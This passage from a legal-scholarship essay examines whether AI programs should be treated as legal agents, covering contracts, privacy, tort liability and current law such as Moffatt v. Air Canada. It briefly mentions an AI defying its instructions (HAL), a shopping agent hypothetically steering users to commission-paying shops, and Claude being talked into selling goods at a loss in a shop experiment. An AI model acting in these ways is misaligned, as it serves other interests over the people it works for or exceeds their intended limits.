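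Chopra and White's theory removes this defence. Under the four conditions, a scanning program knows what is in a message if it can find and use that information. If the program is also the company's legal agent, the company knows it too. Writing alone in The Nation, Chopra went further and argued that Google's use of its advertising program in Gmail would violate the Wiretap Act, a US law against intentionally intercepting communications and using their contents.

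Part of this argument works without agency. On the mere-tool view, a company that scans mail with a program has scanned the mail itself. Chopra's main complaint is that companies use programs for intelligent work and then defend themselves by calling the programs dumb objects. Treating the program as a legal agent allows its knowledge to be attributed to the company, which the mere-tool view has no obvious way to do because a tool knows nothing.

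Attributing the program's knowledge to the company does not settle whether the company broke the law. The Wiretap Act permits interception with consent, for example, so a court would still have to ask what users had agreed to. It would also have to ask exactly what the program knew. A program that matches advertisements to keywords may know that a message mentions Rome without knowing that the writer plans to leave her husband there. Chopra and White allowed for this in 2007, when they predicted that as programs got better at extracting meaning from text, companies would become more likely to be treated as knowing their users' personal information.

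A friend of Chopra's, whom he calls JW, objected that a program's reading is less intrusive than a person's. JW compared it to a police dog sniffing luggage, which American law treats as a special category, less injurious than an officer going through the bag. JW thought people are bothered by what the dog's master learns. If a dog smelled something at JW's house and no officer was there to interpret the alert, JW wasn't sure it would matter.

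Chopra replied that programs can act on what they find without telling anyone. He imagined a credit card company's program that detects a "high-risk pattern" in a customer's purchases and cuts off the card with no human involved. He then replaced JW's dog with a robot that detects cocaine on a bag, matches the owner's face to a photograph, and sets off other programs that close the owner's bank accounts and immobilise the owner's car. In a third example, Chopra e-mails his wife a photograph of his small daughter bathing, and a program finds it and wrongly displays him in Times Square as a sex offender.

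These examples show that a program's access can do harm before any human learns something, but not that all automated reading is equally intrusive. A spam filter that reads a message, deletes it and keeps no record seems closer to JW's unattended dog. Chopra and White's 2007 test can account for this difference because it depends on what a program is able and empowered to do with the data.

The examples also don't fit the four conditions well. A program that labels Chopra a sex offender does not know that he is one, because the label is false. Similarly, the customer whose card stops working may not be a risk. In such cases the victim is complaining about what the program did with the data, so attributing the program's acts to the principal matters more than attributing its knowledge.

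JW also doubted that the law needed to change, because courts could weigh the government's interests against a person's reasonable expectation of privacy. Chopra answered that the change could be modest, as legal agency without personhood would be enough. Gervais and Nay have since similarly argued that attribution through agency achieves the practical aims of proposals for AI personhood.

### Harm to strangers

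In contract law, treating a program as an agent often lets the principal avoid liability that would follow from treating it as a mere tool. In tort, the law of harm, it can make the principal liable where the tool view would not. The book's fourth chapter has separate discussions of programs as instruments and programs as actors.

Suppose the lathe dealer uses a delivery robot, which misjudges a bend and injures a cyclist. If the law treats the robot as an instrument, the cyclist generally must show that the dealer was negligent. According to Seng and Tan, that depends on whether the dealer took reasonable care in selecting, testing, operating and monitoring the robot. Stricter duties can apply to dangerous things, and they cite the book for the principle that people who knowingly use dangerous instruments must guard them. But a dealer who chose a good robot, tested it and monitored it properly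 might owe the cyclist nothing.

If the robot is in the position of an employee, *respondeat superior* applies, and the dealer would have to pay for the robot's careless driving however well the dealer had supervised it. Calling the robot a legal agent would not be enough for the rule to apply, since the rule does not usually cover independent agents such as brokers.

Seng and Tan object that the rule transfers liability from one person to another, so the robot would first have to be a legal person that had committed a wrong. This is a serious difficulty for a theory of agency without personhood. A court could avoid it by attributing the robot's driving, instead of its liability, to the dealer and asking whether a careful human driver would have driven like that. The court would not need to make a finding about the robot's state of mind, but it would be extending existing law.

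They also think the extension is unnecessary. The cyclist must prove a fault in the robot on either approach, and courts can already order the dealer to disclose the robot's records and can sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself. These measures help a cyclist who has difficulty proving that the dealer was careless, but not one injured by a careful dealer's robot. In that case, the choice between the approaches decides who bears the loss. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, would place that loss on the principal. Lior argues that *respondeat superior* suits AI accidents better than comparisons with products, animals or slaves, and that it leads to strict liability, which does not depend on the principal's fault.

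An employer is liable only for what an employee does within the scope of the job, and it is not obvious where a program's job ends. *Machines Without Principals* argues that HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, stopped being anyone's agent when it defied its instructions, like an employee who goes off on a "frolic". If courts accepted this, victims would lose their claim against the principal when a program had gone most badly wrong.

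Disobedience alone should not free the principal from liability. An employer can be liable for an act that its own rules prohibit, and a van driver who speeds to make a delivery is still making the delivery. The idea of a frolic fits employees because they have private lives and purposes, which a delivery robot lacks. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* offers a more practical way to find the scope of a program's job, using the user agreement, the user's prompt and the developer's standing instructions to the model. Those documents would show what the principal had set the program to do, but a court would need to read them broadly enough that a principal could not escape liability by writing "cause no accidents" into the prompt.

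The supplier may be liable as well. Seng and Tan cite the book to support holding software designers and vendors responsible for negligent security flaws that criminals exploit. If an intruder used such a flaw to steer the robot into the cyclist, the cyclist could have a claim against the supplier whether the law treated the robot as an instrument or an employee.

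## Whether agency law fits software: critics, rival accounts and current law

The delivery robot poses a difficulty because courts developed agency law for people. Much of the criticism of Chopra and White's book is that this law fits software badly or isn't needed for it.

### The 2012 symposium

In February 2012 the law professor Frank Pasquale organised an online symposium on the book at the legal blog Concurring Opinions. Chopra answered the contributors over the following weekend and then summarised the exchange on his own website. The criticisms below by DeMott, Kerr, Calo and Matwyshyn come from that summary, in which Chopra describes his own critics' views and gives their reasons only briefly.

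Deborah DeMott of Duke University was especially well placed to judge whether agency law fits software. As Kolt notes, she was the Reporter for the third Restatement of Agency, which classes programs as instruments of their users. According to Chopra, she called the book's use of agency doctrine "lively and ingenious" but disagreed that the doctrine fitted exactly. He replied by defending his reasons for thinking it would work. The law could still be extended without an exact fit, but somebody has to decide which parts of agency law carry over. Kerr had begun to do this in 1999 by leaving out the duties that agents owe their principals.

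By 2012 Kerr objected that the book relied too much on old categories and that artificial agents might need an entirely new legal framework. Yet he also thought the slow progress of the common law was the best way to handle them. Chopra agreed and said the book was only a first attempt. This leaves little to dispute, since common-law judges have to start from the categories they already have.

Ryan Calo, who had accused White and Chopra of anthropomorphism, also said he didn't know whether an autonomous robot was like a hammer. Chopra found this bizarre and asked whether NASA would send a hammer to explore Mars. His question shows that robots can do things hammers can't, but not that the law should treat them differently, since a robot could drive across Mars by itself and still legally be NASA's equipment. In a later post Calo argued, in Chopra's paraphrase, that "we don't know what to do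 with artificial agents". Chopra admitted that the book was not a comprehensive theory and said its purpose was to show how existing doctrines could start to accommodate programs.

Andrea Matwyshyn examined the contract chapter in detail. Chopra acknowledged the force of her points and expanded on his incentive-based argument that the law should treat a program as distinct from whoever created or deployed it. His reply depends on the economic case for agency, which is stronger for some losses than for others.

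The agency proposal also had support. Ugo Pagallo questioned several parts of the argument for personhood but, as Chopra reported, agreed with the analysis of agency. James Grimmelmann compared programs to other complex systems that the law deals with, such as companies, nations and mobs. In *Complex Systems and Law*, a post on his blog, The Laboratorium, he described *Pompeii Estates v. Consolidated Edison*, in which a New York power company wrongly cut off a customer's electricity, tried a kind of "the computer did it" defence, and lost. Grimmelmann thought the excuse was no better than blaming "Bob the lineman". Bob is an employee, so the comparison fits Chopra and White's proposal, but the company would also have lost if the court had treated the computer as a tool.

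### Programs as instruments

Seng and Tan think the law can reach such results without agency, through what they call the instrumentality principle, their version of the mere-tool view. They take an illustration from the Restatement, in which an owner trains a dog to fetch beer from a local shop and pays for it later. If the dog one day fetches beer without being told to, the owner still owes the shop for it, though the dog is not the owner's agent.

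Courts have long treated machines in a similar way. In 1933 an American court accepted that a coin-operated gas meter could make a sale "without any working human agency". In *Thornton v. Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English court found a contract between a driver and a garage whose machine had issued the ticket. In *Chwee Kin Keong v. Digilandmall.com* (2004), a Singapore seller's website automatically confirmed orders for laser printers at mistakenly low prices. The court found that the buyers had made contracts, but it set them aside for mistake. That ruling is evidence against Kerr's argument that a principal who uses a mere tool can't plead mistake.

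Chopra and White argued that the instrument approach led American courts to inconsistent results. They cited disputes about a coin-operated locker and a bank's night deposit box, in which the courts seemed to reason that an object cannot consent. Seng and Tan respond that the locker case depended on whether the locker company had exclusive control of the contents. In the deposit case, they say, the court accepted that the bank had become responsible for looking after the bag, but held that the bank did not owe the customer the money until it accepted the deposit. Seng and Tan have the stronger argument, since on their reading the courts disagreed about the kind of transaction, not about whether a machine could carry it out.

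But the machines in these cases applied terms that a person had fixed. *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which Seng and Tan also cite, is closer to the sale of the lens. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, B2C2's trading software made trades at roughly 250 times the market rate, in B2C2's favour. Singapore's Court of Appeal let B2C2 keep the proceeds. The majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed to decide whether there had been a mistake that would undo the trades. The dissenting judge would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

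The dissent is close to Chopra and White's test of what the other party could reasonably believe. Under that test, the traders on the losing side would probably not have been bound by the trades, because nobody could reasonably think they had agreed to such a rate. The majority's approach works for a program like B2C2's, whose programmer can predict what it will do because it always produces the same output from the same input. It would work badly for an agent built on a language model, because the programmer may have no belief about a particular deal.

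Seng and Tan deny that this sort of unpredictability amounts to autonomy, since people set the goals and limits within which every program operates. In 2021 they concluded that the question of legal agency could wait until there was "Strong AI", meaning a conscious system able to solve an arbitrarily wide variety of tasks. Programs have since become much more general. Kolt describes agents that plan and carry out open-ended projects using web browsers and other software. Their other condition, consciousness, is irrelevant to contracts under the objective theory of intention.

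In their later chapter, *Agency Law and AI* (2024), Seng and Tan call the agency problem "overstated" and say that treating programs as instruments places the correct duties on their human developers and operators. This is a good answer to a company that wants to blame its software, but it is less helpful when the operator has been careful and the only question is whether a strange contract should be binding.

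### Agreements and constructive agents

Shawn Bayern, an American legal scholar, would also do without agency, but for a different reason. In *Algorithms, Agreements, and Agency* (2020), he argues that the law of agreements is a simpler way for the law to recognise algorithms. Most agency law, he writes, "translates very poorly" to things without intent, reasonable understanding or legal personality. An algorithm need not act on anyone's behalf to have legal effects. For example, a farm and a mill could agree that the price of wheat each month will be whatever a certain program calculates. The program's figure would bind them because they had agreed to use it, just as a figure in a newspaper would if they had chosen that instead.

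This explains contracts between parties who have dealt with each other before, without requiring a theory of what the program is. It explains less about the photographer and the camera dealer, who had agreed on nothing before their programs interacted. A court could look for the photographer's agreement in the instruction to the buying program, but it would still have to explain why the dealer could rely on an instruction that wasn't given to the dealer. An agreement also doesn't help the injured cyclist, who never made one.

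Scholz would apply agency law to algorithms that have the job of choosing terms, but would treat those that work like calculators as tools. Scholz calls an algorithm that chooses terms a "constructive agent". The law would treat it as an agent, but not as a person, when deciding what its principal knew and intended. Scholz is mainly concerned with "black box" algorithms, whose reasoning people can't follow. A company that uses one has a general intention to make contracts but may have shown no intention to accept the particular terms.

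Chopra and White argue that the authority the principal gives beforehand supplies the missing consent. Scholz expects companies to rely mostly on ratification, because they can't foresee every decision well enough to authorise it. Ratification requires objective evidence that the company knew what the algorithm had done and chose to be bound. Scholz suggests a company could supply this evidence by running a second program that reports on the algorithm in real time, by insuring against the algorithm's unpredictability, or by having a person approve each transaction.

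Some of these suggestions work better than others. Human approval would show consent, but it would defeat the purpose of a program that trades in milliseconds. Insurance shows that a company expected surprises, but not that it knew of any particular deal. Ratification also brings back the problem of the dishonest Roman master, which apparent authority would have to solve.

Scholz's approach can also be harsher than Chopra and White's. The DAO was an investment fund that ran on computer code, and in 2016 a hacker used a flaw in the code to take money from it. Scholz would treat the DAO as an agent whose code could bind its investors, so they could not recover the money, and the hacker could even sue if it were withheld. Scholz accepts this result because it would make the creators of such funds more careful. Chopra and White's test would probably protect the investors, since the hacker could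 not reasonably believe they had authorised the fund to give their money away.

Scholz's strongest argument for agency is that if an algorithm is a constructive agent, a court can attribute its aims to the company that uses it. This matters because some trading practices are illegal in the United States only if the trader acts intentionally or recklessly. The federal regulator of futures markets has had difficulty bringing cases against companies whose algorithms engage in these practices, because the companies' own intentions seem too remote from the trades. The instrument theory has no equally direct way to attribute either aims or knowledge to a company.

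### What statutes and decisions do now

In the United States, legislation has settled the simplest part of the contracting problem. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a model statute that 47 states had adopted by 2017, according to Scholz. Section 14 lets the "electronic agents" of two parties form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did. The photographer and the camera dealer could therefore have a contract even though both were asleep.

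Scholz says that the Act includes an understanding of algorithms as agents. Seng and Tan point instead to its official comments, which describe an electronic agent as a "tool" with "no independent volition of its own". Their reading is better, so the Act treats programs as tools even though it calls them agents. But the drafters foresaw programs that might "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and said that courts could then interpret the definition to recognise the new abilities. The Act establishes that two programs can form a contract, but Scholz is right that it leaves other questions open, such as whether a seller must honour every price its program quotes.

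The federal E-SIGN Act protects contracts made through electronic agents only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. It follows neither theory and leaves other law to determine when an action is attributable.

International rules began with the tool view. Seng and Tan quote the secretariat of UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, which explained that under a 2005 convention on electronic contracts an automatic message should count as "originating" from the person or company on whose behalf the system operates. UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template for national legislation, attributes a system's actions by whatever procedure the parties have agreed or, if they have agreed on none, to the person who uses the system to perform them. Attribution does not depend on the program's authority, so this is not agency law.

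The Model Law also offers countries an optional rule for unexpected actions by automated systems. A party can't rely on what the other side's system did if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew, or should have known, this. The rule would release the dealer from selling a lathe for 9 dollars, and it comes close to Chopra and White's treatment of erratic behaviour. Legislators can therefore adopt the most attractive part of the agency solution without calling a program an agent.

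*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision about a chatbot, though it comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia whose rulings don't bind other courts. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after his grandmother's death, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars for negligent misrepresentation.

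The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, which is closer to the tool view than to agency. Air Canada's argument against Moffatt would also have failed under agency law, because the airline put the chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions and so led them to believe that the chatbot could explain the fares.

California has barred a similar excuse. Since January 2026, a state law known as AB 316 has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, such as that the system did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. The law adopts neither theory, because it removes an argument without defining what a program is. The cyclist would still have to prove that the dealer was liable, but the dealer could hardly argue that the robot had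 gone off on a "frolic" of its own.

### Agency law without legal agents

Some recent scholars use agency law mainly to identify what can go wrong when people delegate work to software. Kolt, who calls Chopra and White's book the most comprehensive treatment of its subject, considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent should report back, or whether it may delegate part of the job to another agent. Agency lawyers know these as problems of authority, information and delegation. Kolt adds loyalty as a fourth problem but doubts that the usual remedies will work on software, and so proposes new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible and to assign liability for them.

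Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more sceptical of applying the doctrine directly. They treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and look for ways to meet it through engineering. To limit an agent's authority, they rely on application programming interfaces, through which one program sends requests to another. A bank or an online shop can refuse any request its interface doesn't permit. They think such controls are arguably stronger than the discipline the law imposes on human agents.

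Interfaces work best for limits that somebody can state exactly. A shop's interface can reject an expired card, but it cannot detect that a buyer who ordered a hundred mugs wanted only one. Desai and Riedl therefore also want agents to give explanations, so that users can prevent or reverse mistakes. They find that value alignment, the training meant to make AI systems behave as people want, has no equivalent of an agent's duty to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, and they propose to add one.

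Loyalty is difficult for Chopra and White's theory because a program may serve others besides its user. In their eBay example, the bidder is the principal, but eBay runs the bidding program and earns more when the final price is higher. If a shopping agent steers its user towards shops that pay its developer a commission, the developer begins to look like a hidden second principal. A human broker who did this secretly would breach the duty of loyalty. A program can't owe that duty, so the law would have to place it on the developer.

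Gervais and Nay stay closer to Chopra and White. They separate a program's legal status from attribution and governance, so a court can attribute the program's conduct to someone without first deciding its status. They also propose factors for deciding when a court should treat that conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and apply their framework to wrongful-death claims against a chatbot provider. Their approach to intent is narrower than the intentional stance Chopra defends, because a court could find that a trading program had aimed to mislead the market without accepting a general theory of intentionality.

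### How far a program resembles a good employee

Chopra and White compare a program to a good employee, whose unsupervised decisions stay within predictable limits. A recent case tests that comparison. Desai and Riedl mention a business that The New York Times described in April 2026. Its founder used AI tools to build a sales website, produce advertisements and handle customer service. The software got some prices wrong. The founder honoured the prices quoted to customers and kept testing the software to prevent further errors.

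The comparison with an employee partly holds. A shopkeeper whose new assistant misquotes a price will often honour it, as the founder did, and if the price was plausible, apparent authority would probably have obliged the founder to do so anyway. But the software had gone beyond the limits the founder wanted, and the founder did not rely on its judgement afterwards. An employer can usually expect an assistant to remember a correction and apply it to similar cases, whereas the founder had to keep testing the software.

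Desai and Riedl also cite a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office. Customers persuaded Claude to sell goods at a loss, and it stocked up on tungsten cubes for a fridge meant for food and drink. Claude also turned down an offer that would have brought a markup of 567%.

Few of these decisions would count as erratic behaviour in Chopra and White's sense. Shops sometimes sell below cost, and a wholesaler has no reason to refuse an order for metal cubes. Agency law would therefore bind the owner to most of these decisions, even though a good employee would have made none of them. The reasonable-belief test protects principals against absurd bargains, but not against a series of bad but plausible ones. It might help with the discounts, because a customer who has talked a program into selling at a loss has some reason to suspect the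 owner would object. A customer who accepts the price on the screen has no such reason, so the owner would bear the loss.
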